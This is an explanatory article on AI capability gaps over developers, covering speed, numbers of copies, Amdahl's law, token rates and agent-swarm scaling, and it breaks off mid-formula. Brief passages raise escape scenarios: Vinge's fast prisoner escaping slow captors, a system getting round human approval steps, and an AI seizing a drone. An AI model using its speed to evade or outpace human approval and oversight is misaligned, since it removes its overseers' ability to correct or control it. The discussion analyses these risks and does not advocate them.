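# Capability gaps between AI systems and their developers: speed, scale and limits

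## What a capability gap is and which human steps might limit it

A capability gap is the difference between what an artificial intelligence (AI) system and its developer can do on a specified kind of task. "Developer" here means the organisation that trains and runs the system, including its staff and the AI tools they use. Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, programs that learn to read and write from vast amounts of text. They process text in small units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. An agent is such a model running in a loop with tools, so it can carry out a task over many steps.

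An AI system can be ahead of people on one task and behind them on another. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report on its own work, Anthropic judged that its Claude models were level with or ahead of skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but well behind them at choosing which goals to pursue. Suppose the gap widened until a system could solve in an afternoon a research problem that would take its developers a year. The developers would still want to read the answer and approve what the system proposed to do next, and producing a better system would still require a long training run. Whether the system would have to wait for its developers depends on what it does better than they do, and on whether its work has to go through them at all.

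### Speed, number and quality

The usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) described three forms that a greater-than-human intellect could take. A speed advantage means doing the same thinking as a person in less time. An advantage in number, which Bostrom called "collective", comes from many smaller intellects working together, and it grows when someone adds more of them or organises them better. A quality advantage means solving problems that people could not solve in practice, even with more time or more people. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, compares the three to a baker making a cake faster, making more cakes, or making better ones. In the EA Forum's rendering of Bostrom's definition, a collective superintelligence vastly outperforms any existing cognitive system across many very general domains.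 The same advantages can also exist in much smaller amounts, and on a single kind of task.

Ten people working for a day do as much thinking as one person working for a day at ten times normal speed, but the fast person has an advantage when each step of a task depends on the one before. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of searching the internet for a single fact, which someone working ten times faster would find in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. People who divide work also spend time communicating. It is therefore easier to replace many minds with one fast mind than the reverse. Current models already write faster than people, and a developer can run as many copies as its computers can hold, so AI systems already have both advantages, though how much each helps depends on the task.

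The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), doubted that speed was the important part. He called a human-equivalent mind that runs faster "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something that differed in kind. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a millionfold speed-up, those thousand years would pass in under nine hours, and the dog would presumably still be unable to follow a proof.

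The argument is sound as a point about speed. If a dog could never reach the answer however long it had, making it think a million times faster wouldn't help. The argument applies less well to a system that already does much of what a researcher does. Unlike a dog, a human-level system could spend its thousand years studying minds like its own and designing a better one. It could also keep notes and build on them, which is how people came to understand things that nobody could have worked out alone in a lifetime. Bostrom similarly argued that the three forms differ in their "direct reach" but share the same indirect reach, because each could eventually produce the others. Vinge granted in a parenthesis that a cleverly rewired dog mind might be another matter, though a slightly shorter text of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), lacks that remark.

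Vinge also thought that speed alone could be dangerous. He imagined a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner feels like about half a minute to them. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out over some years of his own time.

### One person, a team or a company

An AI system may be far more capable than any one engineer but less capable than the company that employs her. AISafety.info, a project that writes introductory articles on AI risk, applies Bostrom's terms to corporations and finds that they come closest to the collective form. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. However many people it hires, it cannot write an operating system in a minute or play great chess at one second a move. The article adds that ten thousand average physicists would probably have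 failed to invent Einstein's general relativity. This last example is untested conjecture, but it illustrates what a quality advantage over an organisation would look like.

Which advantage matters depends on the system's opponent. Against one person, a system can win by number alone, because a thousand competent copies will outproduce any individual on work that divides into pieces. Number matters less against a firm with thousands of staff. If the firm also runs last year's models, it has both number and speed, so the newest system needs better thinking to open much of a gap. If the firm can use the newest system itself and rely on the results, it matches that system's output by definition. The narrower problem that remains is whether anyone on the staff can tell a good result from a bad one.

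Large organisations have broad abilities but react slowly. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a chain store, which can respond to a shoplifter only as quickly as the nearest employee can move. Any intelligence the chain has beyond that employee's went into procedures and incentives that it developed over months or years. Similarly, a developer surprised by a fast system might employ thousands of clever people, but for the first hour it would have to rely on the judgement of whoever was on duty.

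### One development cycle

In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) reported on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with AI companies, officials and academics. They found little data on which activities make up AI research and development, and no widely accepted picture of it. Companies also overlap and repeat steps. The sequence below is therefore simplified but still useful.

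Developing an AI system begins with research experiments. Staff form a hypothesis, write the code to test it, train small models, and interpret the results. The computing power they use for this is called experiment compute. The result of one experiment often informs the design of the next, so some experiments have to run in order.

When the staff settle on a design, they start the main training run. Thousands of processors go through an enormous amount of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well. People watch the run and intervene when it goes wrong, but how long it takes depends on the computers.

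Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that checks the answer, or another model. Someone also has to build the environments in which the model practises, and AI tools have begun to take over some of this work. An employee of one leading company told the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand environments, far more than he could have made himself.

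The developer then tests the model for ability, faults and dangerous uses. Toner and colleagues found that developers' own researchers often start working with a model before the public can. Before release, the developer decides who may have access and with what safeguards. Finally, customers adopt the new system and rearrange their work around it.

| Step | What waits for people | What waits for computers | What waits for the physical world |
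|---|---|---|---|
| Research experiments | Choosing ideas, judging results | Running the trials | New chips and power, once existing capacity is full |
| Main training run | The decision to start, some repairs | Nearly all of the run | Failed parts, cooling, electricity |
| Reinforcement | Setting goals and standards, grading where no program can | Generating and scoring attempts | Tasks that involve real equipment |
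| Testing | Designing tests, reading results, signing off | Running the tests | Laboratory trials, where a risk calls for them |
| Internal use | Directing and reviewing the work | Inference, meaning running the trained model | Little, for work on software |
| Release | Approval, contracts, legal duties | Capacity to serve customers | Data centres to hold that capacity |
| Adoption | Trust, training, new procedures | Connecting old software to new | Machinery, buildings, clinical trials |

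Steps in the "people" column are human-paced, meaning that people or institutions set how long they take. Faster thinking does not by itself shorten a committee's notice period or the time it takes to build a power station. Anthropic names chip fabrication, electricity grid expansion and the bandwidth of the connections between machines as constraints that might become limiting before intelligence does.

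### A running system and its successor

Some of these steps limit what an existing system can do, while others limit only how soon a better one arrives, and people arguing about AI progress often confuse the two. The main training run is the clearest example of the second kind. It is over by the time the model is at work, so a slow run delays the next system without slowing the present one. Long training times are therefore a reason to expect delays between models, but not a reason to think that a finished model cannot suddenly outrun its developers in the meantime.

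Requiring a person to approve each action slows the running system, but it delays its successor only if the system is helping to build it.

A human-paced step slows a running system only if the system's task depends on that step. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, and that the bottleneck in cyber defence then moved from finding flaws to patching them. Defenders had to wait for people to patch the flaws, but an attacker with the same list could have exploited them in the meantime. Even when a task requires human approval, that requirement restrains the system only while the system cannot get round it or does not try, as Vinge's prisoner illustrates.

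Release and adoption seem to be the slowest steps of the cycle, and they delay a model's effects on hospitals, factories and government offices. They need not delay the next model, because the developer can use a new model in its own research before releasing it. Toner and colleagues add that a company may keep its best model to itself for longer as the model becomes more valuable for research. Release would then be slow even though development was fast.

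### Amdahl's law

How much does one slow step matter if everything else becomes very fast? Computer scientists have a standard formula for this, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If p is the share of the original work that someone speeds up, and s is the factor by which that share gets faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI speeds up 90% of the work in a 100-day development cycle a thousandfold, those 90 days shrink to about two hours. The other 10 days don't change, so the cycle takes 10.09 days and runs about 9.9 times faster. Those 10 days are now the bottleneck, the step that limits the speed of the whole cycle. Even an infinite speed-up of the 90% would make the cycle only 10 times faster. A tenfold speed-up already makes it 5.3 times faster, so going from tenfold to a thousandfold does not quite double the overall speed. Halving the 10 unchanged days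 would then raise it from 9.9 to nearly 20 times.

Anthropic expected human code review to become a bottleneck if people could not review code as quickly as Claude writes it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company says this has happened and calls it a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

Forecasts of extreme acceleration are hard to reconcile with the formula. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, AI research runs at up to 2,000 times its unaided pace by the time AI surpasses the best people at every cognitive task. At that speed, a research cycle that once took a year could include only about four hours of unaccelerated work, even if everything else took no time. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay in response, objected that research includes data cleaning, the design of evaluations and safety testing, among other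 things, and that some of these would surely be hard to speed up. A comment in the discussion thread *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* calculated that if AI gives little help with 10 activities out of 200, and those make up at least 1% of the workload, progress can be at most 100 times faster.

A speed advantage weakens this example. A system that only matches people at the ten stubborn activities, but thinks thirty times faster, finishes them in a thirtieth of the time, which raises the ceiling from 100 to 3,000. This works only for steps that consist of thinking and that the system can do competently. Choosing experiments faster does not make up for choosing them badly, and a training run takes just as long however fast the system thinks.

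The deeper difficulty is that Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps, each of which must still happen and still yields what it did before. *AI 2027* challenged the assumption that yields stay the same. It gave the example of an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but cannot help carry them out, which takes half of researchers' time. Amdahl's law allows at most a doubling in the number of experiments. But if researchers now learn, say, three times as much from each one, progress is six times faster. The essay's answer was that research is a mixture of many activities, that better choices in one cannot always make up for slowness in another, and that AI would probably develop good judgement about experiments late.

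Its author later conceded part of the argument in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had pointed out that each milestone in the forecast can be read as describing the system's weakest relevant ability, so a "superhuman AI researcher" is by definition good at whatever would otherwise slow research down. On that reading, the Amdahl objection no longer applies once a milestone is reached. But this moves the difficulty into the time needed to build such a system, as the author acknowledged. It also leaves open how far a very capable system could work around shortages of computing power or data, a question to which economists' models of research give different answers.

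A capable system may also drop a slow step or replace it. Toner and colleagues mention replacing physical trials with simulation, which roboticists already use for much of their training, and automated laboratories in materials science. A developer in a hurry can skip a review. New human steps can also appear. In what the workshop report calls the "expanding pie" model, each round of automation uncovers new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, and people remain central even while research moves very fast. So the value of p measured in this year's cycle is a poor guide to the ceiling on a later one, which could be higher or lower than that value suggests.

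## Thinking speed

The argument that AI could think far faster than people starts with hardware. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while the switches on a computer chip can change state billions of times a second. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's claim that digital components could be ten million times faster than neurons and could communicate about two million times faster. On this view, a mind running on chips could think thousands or even millions of times faster than a person.

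Bostrom's examples concern a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical program that would copy a human brain closely enough to think as its owner did. In the passage that Chen (2023) quotes in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, an emulation running at 10,000 times the speed of a brain reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is right, since a five-hour afternoon at 10,000 times normal speed contains nearly six years of thinking, about as long as a doctorate takes. But Bostrom assumed the speed-up to show what it would mean. Faster thinking also would not make cells grow faster, so a thesis that depended on growing them for a year would still take a year.

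In *slow motion videos as ai risk intuition pumps*, the AI safety researcher Critch (2022) illustrated the hardware ratio with a slow-motion film of passengers on a station platform, who hardly seem to move. After showing people the film, he asked them to imagine AI systems that decide and act ten million times faster than people, while humans stand about like plants or rocks. He had tried the argument on around 30 people, half of them with the film, and thought that those who watched it spent longer working out how things could go wrong. This is informal evidence that the illustration persuades people, but it doesn't show whether the ratio is right. One commenter calculated from the camera's frame rate that the film slows the scene by only about 26 times.

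### From clock ticks to thoughts

Another commenter on Critch's post traced the figure of ten million to dividing the speed of a chip's clock, about a billion ticks a second, by the rate at which a neuron can fire, about a hundred times a second. This ratio compares the smallest working parts of the two systems. It doesn't measure relative thinking speed, which also depends on how many such steps a thought takes in each system.

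The brain makes up for slow parts by having a great many of them. A cell biology paper, *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, cites an estimate of about a hundred trillion synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. It notes that neurons in the cortex typically fire only a few times a second. At three times a second, that comes to 300 trillion signals each second. A processor that handled one signal per tick, at a billion ticks a second, would need about three and a half days to process one second of brain activity.

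Real AI chips carry out many thousands of operations at once, which closes much of this gap. Their useful speed depends mostly on how many operations run in parallel and how quickly data reaches them, and much less on clock rate. Heat also limits speed, because every operation produces some. Several of Critch's commenters thought a ten-million-fold speed-up of a whole mind was implausible for reasons like these. One of them found a hundredfold speed-up "totally plausible" and thought the argument mostly still held at that speed.

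### Measured rates for people and models

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated how much information human behaviour carries. An advanced typist reaches 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits a second. Speech at 160 words a minute, the pace recommended for an instructional talk, comes to 13 bits a second.

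Rates for perception without movement are similar. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it. Identifying one of the cube's roughly 43 billion billion arrangements takes 65 bits, so the champion took in about 12 bits a second. Some entries in their table are higher, including 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech in 17 languages, so "10 bits a second" is best read as an order of magnitude.

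The figure of 10 bits a second measures the pace of human output. It leaves out most of what a brain does, including the computation behind that output. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the measure counts only choices that change the outcome of the task, such as which key a person hits but not how hard. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses, by contrast, take in about a billion bits a second.

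The speed of AI models is usually measured in output tokens per second. The figures below for leading models come from the *LLM Leaderboard* published by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, as of early November 2026. The last row, from Hart's *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (2026), gives the top speed of a small model on a specialised chip. The conversions use three quarters of a word per token.

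| Activity or system | Tokens a second | Words a minute | Multiple of speaking pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced typist | 2.7 | 120 | 0.75 |
| Instructional speech | 3.6 | 160 | 1 |
| Reading, from the 28–45 bits a second above | 7.5–12 | 340–540 | 2–3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 67 | 3,000 | 19 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 89 | 4,000 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 94 | 4,200 | 26 |
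| Claude Haiku 5.5, maximum effort | 235 | 10,600 | 66 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 71,000 | 445 |
| Gemma 4 31B on a Groq LPX system | up to 3,431 | 154,000 | 965 |

Claude Opus 5.5 generates 94 tokens a second, which is about 70 words a second, or 4,200 a minute. That is 26 times the speaker's 160 words a minute, a ratio much closer to that of the slow-motion film than to the ten million in Critch's argument. Comparing bits gives a similar result. At one bit per character, the model's output carries about 350 bits a second, 35 times Zheng and Meister's figure for people.

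Models have a far larger lead in reading. A model can process all the tokens of a document together, because they already exist. *vLLM Tops the Artificial Analysis Leaderboard*, by the developers of the free model-running software vLLM, reports that a large open model, Qwen 3.5 397B, began its reply less than a second after receiving 10,000 tokens. That is 7,500 words, which would take a person 14 to 22 minutes at the reading rates in the table, so the model was roughly a thousand times faster. At that pace, it would read a 100,000-word book in about 13 seconds. The true time would be longer, because long inputs take more computation per token, but the reading speed of Bostrom's book-reading emulation no longer looks fanciful.

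None of these ratios measures thinking speed, because a token and a thought are different units. A token may be a comma or the deciding step of a proof, and the model does a similar amount of computation for either. People also do a lot of thinking without words. A strong chess player may see the right move at a glance, while a language model writes thousands of tokens of analysis. The same model may produce in five tokens a date that the chess player would have to look up. So the factor of 26 is sound for producing text, but for any other kind of work the factor could be much higher or lower.

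### What limits the rate

Why does a chip with a billion ticks a second produce only a hundred or so tokens in that time? Most language models write in a loop:

1. The chip reads the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusted, from memory. It combines them with the latest token and with stored results from the earlier text.
2. The calculation ends in a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one.
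3. The software adds that token to the text and the chip starts again from step 1.

The loop cannot skip ahead, since the hundredth token depends on the ninety-ninth. And the parameters of a large model do not fit beside the chip's arithmetic circuits, so the chip has to fetch them again for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and engineers call these the active parameters. The speed limit for one chip writing one piece of text is then

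tokens per second = memory bandwidth / (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

For a model with 50 billion active parameters at one byte each, the chip must read 50 gigabytes per token. If its memory delivers 8 terabytes a second, it can do this 160 times a second, or once every 6.25 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about two operations per parameter, or 100 billion in total, which a chip capable of a quadrillion a second finishes in a tenth of a millisecond. In the time it takes to produce one token, a clock running at a billion ticks a second ticks 6.25 million times and a neuron firing a hundred times a second would not quite have fired once, so producing a single token uses up almost all of the clock's ten-million-fold speed advantage.

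A real model comes close to the example. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, a news item on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion and an output of 78.1 tokens a second, about half the limit just calculated. A model in service has to read its parameters and also its stored results, which grow with the length of the text. Holding all 1.6 trillion parameters at one byte each would take at least six of Nvidia's 288-gigabyte GB300 chips.

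Faster memory raises the limit directly. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* gives a bandwidth of 15.4 terabytes a second for a chip OpenAI designed to minimize data movement. The same example would run at up to 308 tokens a second on it, though OpenAI does not expect to mass-produce the chip until 2027.

Engineers can also get past the single-chip limit by splitting the model across chips. Eight chips that each hold an eighth of the parameters can read their shares at the same time, raising the limit to 1,280 tokens a second. But the chips have to exchange partial results many times for every token. If those exchanges added one millisecond per token, eight chips would manage about 560 tokens a second, sixty-four would reach about 910, and no number of chips could pass 1,000. The specialised systems avoid much of this delay by keeping parameters in very fast memory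 on the chip. Cerebras, whose chips are the size of a silicon wafer, claims 2,100 to 2,500 tokens a second on Llama 3.3 70B, according to Hart, while Artificial Analysis lists that model at 89 on ordinary services. Cerebras and the start-up Gimlet Labs are aiming for 3,000, as Asianet Newsable reported in *Cerebras Teams Up With Gimlet Labs For AI Inference Cloud*, but nobody has yet measured that speed.

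Another method is to draft tokens ahead. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as it does when reading a document. It keeps the predictions up to the first one it rejects. If each pass yields three tokens on average, the 160 tokens a second in the example become nearly 480, before accounting for the time spent on drafting. The gain is greatest on predictable text, where the small model's predictions are usually right. DeepSeek offers an optional drafting module for its model, and TechRadar describes a related method as common on Nvidia systems.

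With batching, a chip that has fetched a parameter can use it for a hundred users' texts in almost the same time as for one. A hundred users at 160 tokens a second each would get 16,000 tokens a second in total, until the arithmetic or the stored results became the limit. Batching lets the chip run more copies of the model at once, but it doesn't make any copy faster, and large batches usually slow them all a little. A company that wants speed can run smaller batches at a higher cost per token. vLLM's developers point to a service that runs the model DeepSeek V3.2 at 230 tokens a second per user, more than four times what most providers achieve. In February 2026 the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that Anthropic's "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6 would cost six times the ordinary price on long inputs.

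A few models don't generate text one token at a time. Inception's Mercury 2, for example, is a diffusion model, which refines many tokens of a rough draft at once. The news tracker AI := Driven (2026) reported its speed as 1,009 tokens a second according to Inception and about 655 in an independent measurement. Artificial Analysis lists its successor, Mercury 2.5, at 1,178. The limit of about a hundred tokens a second therefore comes from how companies build and serve their best models today, and it could rise a lot without any new physics.

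### Clock time on whole tasks

Models that reason before answering use much of their speed to generate text that the user never needs. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.2 minutes per task on a mixed set of office, coding and science tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. At low effort it averaged 3.1 minutes and scored lower. The 19.2 minutes includes only the time spent generating tokens, according to the company's Korean page, *GPT-6 Astra (Max) 지능, 성능 및 가격 분석*. Artificial Analysis measured Astra's speed at 45 to 71 tokens a second that autumn, so it could generate 50,000 to 80,000 tokens in that time. A person would need four to six hours to read that much aloud.

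Some of Critch's commenters imagined a fast AI that could consider each sentence from several angles and look things up without the user noticing a delay. The best models cannot yet do this at full effort. Claude Opus 5.5 at its maximum setting took more than ten minutes to begin its answer in Artificial Analysis' tests, although Astra at low effort began within about three seconds.

An agent also has to wait for things outside the model, such as web pages, test programs and other people's replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reported that Astra, with improved software around it, completed web tasks 1.9 times faster than the Sol setup. Part of that gain came from the software. The announcement gives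 no human times for these tasks, so the figures show that agents are getting faster but not how much faster than people they are.

Time spent waiting for tests and experiments reduces an AI agent's speed advantage over a person. Suppose a programming agent writes 60,000 tokens at 94 a second, which takes just under 11 minutes, and runs a one-minute test twenty times. It finishes in about 31 minutes. A person who worked through the same text at speaking pace would need 4.7 hours plus the same twenty minutes, so the agent's 26-fold lead in writing shrinks to about tenfold on the whole task. With one six-hour experiment instead of the tests, the agent would be 1.7 times as fast as the person. Amdahl's law implies that even an agent that wrote instantly would be only 1.8 times as fast.

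Several replies to Critch raised the same difficulty for machines that move. One commenter pointed out that making a drone fly a hundred times faster would take about ten thousand times the energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. An AI that seized an existing drone could choose its targets sooner but could not fly it faster than its motors allowed. *Superintelligence 5* mentions Bostrom's suggestion that a very fast mind might partly avoid the problem by being very small or by staying in a virtual world, where events are also fast. Software work is already similar, since an agent that searches a code base for flaws or looks for a proof may hardly need to wait for the outside world.

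In work of that kind, even the modest measured ratio gives the system a large lead over any one person. A commenter compared the situation to a contest in which one side gets only four days a year. If the system were 26 times faster, people would get two weeks. The commenter added that the side with less time might meet in a more secure room, but that this would hardly make up for the difference. How quickly people can react during an incident is a separate matter, since they may be asleep or waiting for permission.

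Speed alone does not improve the work, as Vinge's dog illustrates. One of Critch's readers objected that the slow-motion film encourages people to picture an AI as a sped-up human mind, when it may see the world differently. Faster models are also not always more capable. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, among the fastest models on Artificial Analysis' list, writes 428 tokens a second and scores 14 on the company's Intelligence Index, while Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59 at less than a quarter of the speed. Nemotron could write four drafts in the time Opus takes to write one, but on most of the harder problems all four would probably be wrong.

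## Many copies working at once

A developer that cannot make one copy of a model think faster can still run more copies. Training a leading model takes months on thousands of chips, but it produces a file of numbers that any suitable computer can load to run a copy as able as the original. Adding a copy therefore requires only spare chips, whereas a new human researcher needs twenty-odd years of schooling. The developer has a cluster of spare chips when training ends, because the computers that trained the model can also run it.

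### How many copies a training cluster can run

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, compared with two for running the model, because the computers also have to work out how each parameter should change. A cluster that trained a model on D tokens in T seconds could therefore run it at up to

tokens per second = 3D / T

whatever the model's size.

Suppose the training run covered 50 trillion tokens in 90 days. That is 6.4 million tokens a second, so the limit for running the model is about 19 million tokens a second. Chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for memory, so suppose they reach only a third of that limit, or 6.4 million. If each copy writes 94 tokens a second, as Claude Opus 5.5 does, the cluster can run about 68,000 copies.

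If the copies wrote only at speaking pace, the same cluster could run about 1.8 million of them, but the total amount of text would be the same. A forecaster who assumes 1.8 million copies, each 26 times faster than a person, counts the speed advantage twice.

This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Long documents take more computation per token, and each copy's stored results use memory, which may run out before computing capacity does. But agents waiting for a test to finish leave their chips free for other agents. A developer may own several clusters, but it also needs some of that capacity to serve customers.

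The number of copies can grow without new chips. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated that the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability halves about every six months. At that rate, the same cluster could run four times as many copies after a year. They argue that soon after AI can do all the work of AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. The estimate above supports their claim about headcount, since AI companies employ thousands of researchers, not millions.

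### Geniuses by the million

The best-known name for this idea is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", from the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In an October 2026 essay on large groups of agents, the futurist Ramez Naam describes this as millions of minds, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in many fields and working much faster than a person. Amodei's phrase thus combines all three advantages. The cluster estimate makes millions of copies plausible, at least at human speed, but it doesn't measure how capable each copy would be.

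Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in his Hinton Lectures of November 2026 that there could soon be billions of AI agents that are better than the best people at almost everything and think much faster. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he expects this in about four years if progress continues as it has since 2018.

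Getting from 68,000 fast copies to a billion would take a 15,000-fold increase. If the cost halved eight times in four years, the same budget would run 256 times as many copies, and more and better chips would have to provide the remaining factor of about 57. That seems within reach, since the world already has many large clusters. But this calculation assumes the copies don't improve. A developer that spends the savings on running a larger, smarter model can't also spend them on running more copies. The forecast of billions of superior agents therefore depends mostly on how fast the models improve.

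### What large groups have done

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. It is one of the seven Millennium Problems, each of which has a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to Naam, around 10,000 agents worked at the same time for 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* puts the computing cost in the millions of dollars. If the total was under $10 million, each agent-hour cost less than $12.

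The solution has not won the prize. The Clay Institute's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, during which other mathematicians can look for mistakes, so it cannot win before September 2028.

It is also unclear how much the number of agents mattered. Noam Brown, who has led OpenAI's work on cooperating agents, said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 of them. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tried this because such runs are expensive. Brown gave using many agents less than 10% of the credit and said the main cause was a very powerful model.

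Much smaller groups had also come close. The night before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge announced that they had solved three closely related problems with the help of a language model. OpenAI had used the same broad approach. The next day, Peter Woit of Columbia University wrote a blog post, *A Modest Proposal*, asking for a detailed account of the agents, training data and prompts OpenAI had used. This would help show how much the 10,000 agents contributed, as opposed to the model and the choice of approach.

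Agents ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, in 11 days. Porting a program means rewriting it for a different programming language or type of machine. The work suits many agents because a program comes in separate files and the old version shows what the new one should do. Anthropic also runs roughly 30,000 agents at a time on its main internal platform, a little under half the number in the cluster estimate. Most of these presumably work on separate jobs for different people, so the figure shows how much work a company can hand out, but not how well 30,000 agents would do on one problem.

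### How much the next copy adds

Economists often describe the returns to adding workers with a power law:

output = (number of workers)^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well the work divides among workers. If λ is 1, twice as many workers produce twice as much. If λ is below 1, workers interfere with each other, and doubling the output takes 2^(1/λ) times as many of them. That is four times as many when λ is 0.5 and 32 times as many when λ is 0.2.

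Naam writes that Eth and Davidson assume in their illustrative model that doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers. He reports a stronger assumption from a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In that paper, doubling the research labour makes AI software improve about 2.6 times as fast, an exponent of 1.38. Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimated a much lower exponent of 0.5 to 0.7 for groups of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Understanding AI quotes him as saying this is in line with economists' estimates for human teams.

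| Exponent | Where it comes from | Workers needed to double output | Output from 1,000 times as many workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.38 | Chan and colleagues' assumption | 1.7 times as many | 13,700 times |
| 1 | Eth and Davidson's assumption | 2 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.7 | Ord's upper estimate | 2.7 times | 126 times |
| 0.5 | Ord's lower estimate | 4 times | 32 times |
| 0.2 | Naam's example of steep losses | 32 times | 4 times |

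A developer that replaced a thousand researchers with a million equally good copies would work either four times or many thousands of times faster, depending on the exponent.

Returns can also be worse than any power law. If they are logarithmic, each doubling of the group adds the same fixed amount, so going from 1,000 agents to 2,000 helps only as much as going from one to two. Naam reviewed experiments and concluded that more agents finish work sooner, but gains on harder problems are logarithmic or weaker. He argues that such returns could not sustain a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating progress from AI improving its own software without more hardware. He had found a similar pattern at OpenAI, where researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments.

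### Experiments with groups of agents

One of the largest published tests supports Naam's claims about both speed and difficulty. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) had groups of up to 1,024 agents rebuild well-known programs from scratch in six hours, without internet access. The agents had no manager, so each one chose a piece of the work, announced its choice, tested what it wrote and merged it into a shared copy. The score was the share of tests on which the new program behaved like the original.

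On the five hardest programs, one agent averaged 19.3%, eight agents 20.7%, 32 agents 26.5% and 128 agents 28.8%. Zhan and colleagues tried 1,024 agents only on pandoc, which converts documents between formats. The score on pandoc rose from 33.9% for one agent to 50.9% for 128 and 55.1% for 1,024. The first seven doublings of the number of agents added about 2.4 percentage points each and the last three about 1.4 each, so returns were weaker than logarithmic. The work was crowded with 1,024 agents, since the original pandoc has about 104,000 lines of code, or roughly 100 per agent.

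The gain in speed was larger. On pandoc, 128 agents passed 30% within half an hour, 32 within an hour and eight within an hour and a half. Sixteen times as many agents reached the same score in a third of the time, so speed grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 0.4, a little below Ord's range. This figure is rough because the measurements were half an hour apart.

Anthropic reported something similar in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks. According to Understanding AI, the card showed the biggest improvement between one agent and ten. A group of 100 was far ahead after two hours, but groups of 10 and 30 caught up with more time.

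How a developer organises the agents also matters. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a fairly small model 12 tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips or writing a formal proof. Each agent worked for 12 hours and could call a program that scored its attempts. They compared three ways of using 100 agents: 100 agents working alone, one team of 100 sharing a forum, and ten separate teams of ten. In each case only the best result counted.

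The ten teams of ten beat the solo agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. They also beat the single large team by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried one. The large team performed worse with 100 agents than with 64. When agents worked alone, the first 50 provided at least 81% of the gain from 100.

Statistics explains much of this. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is

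best score = μ + σ × a(N)

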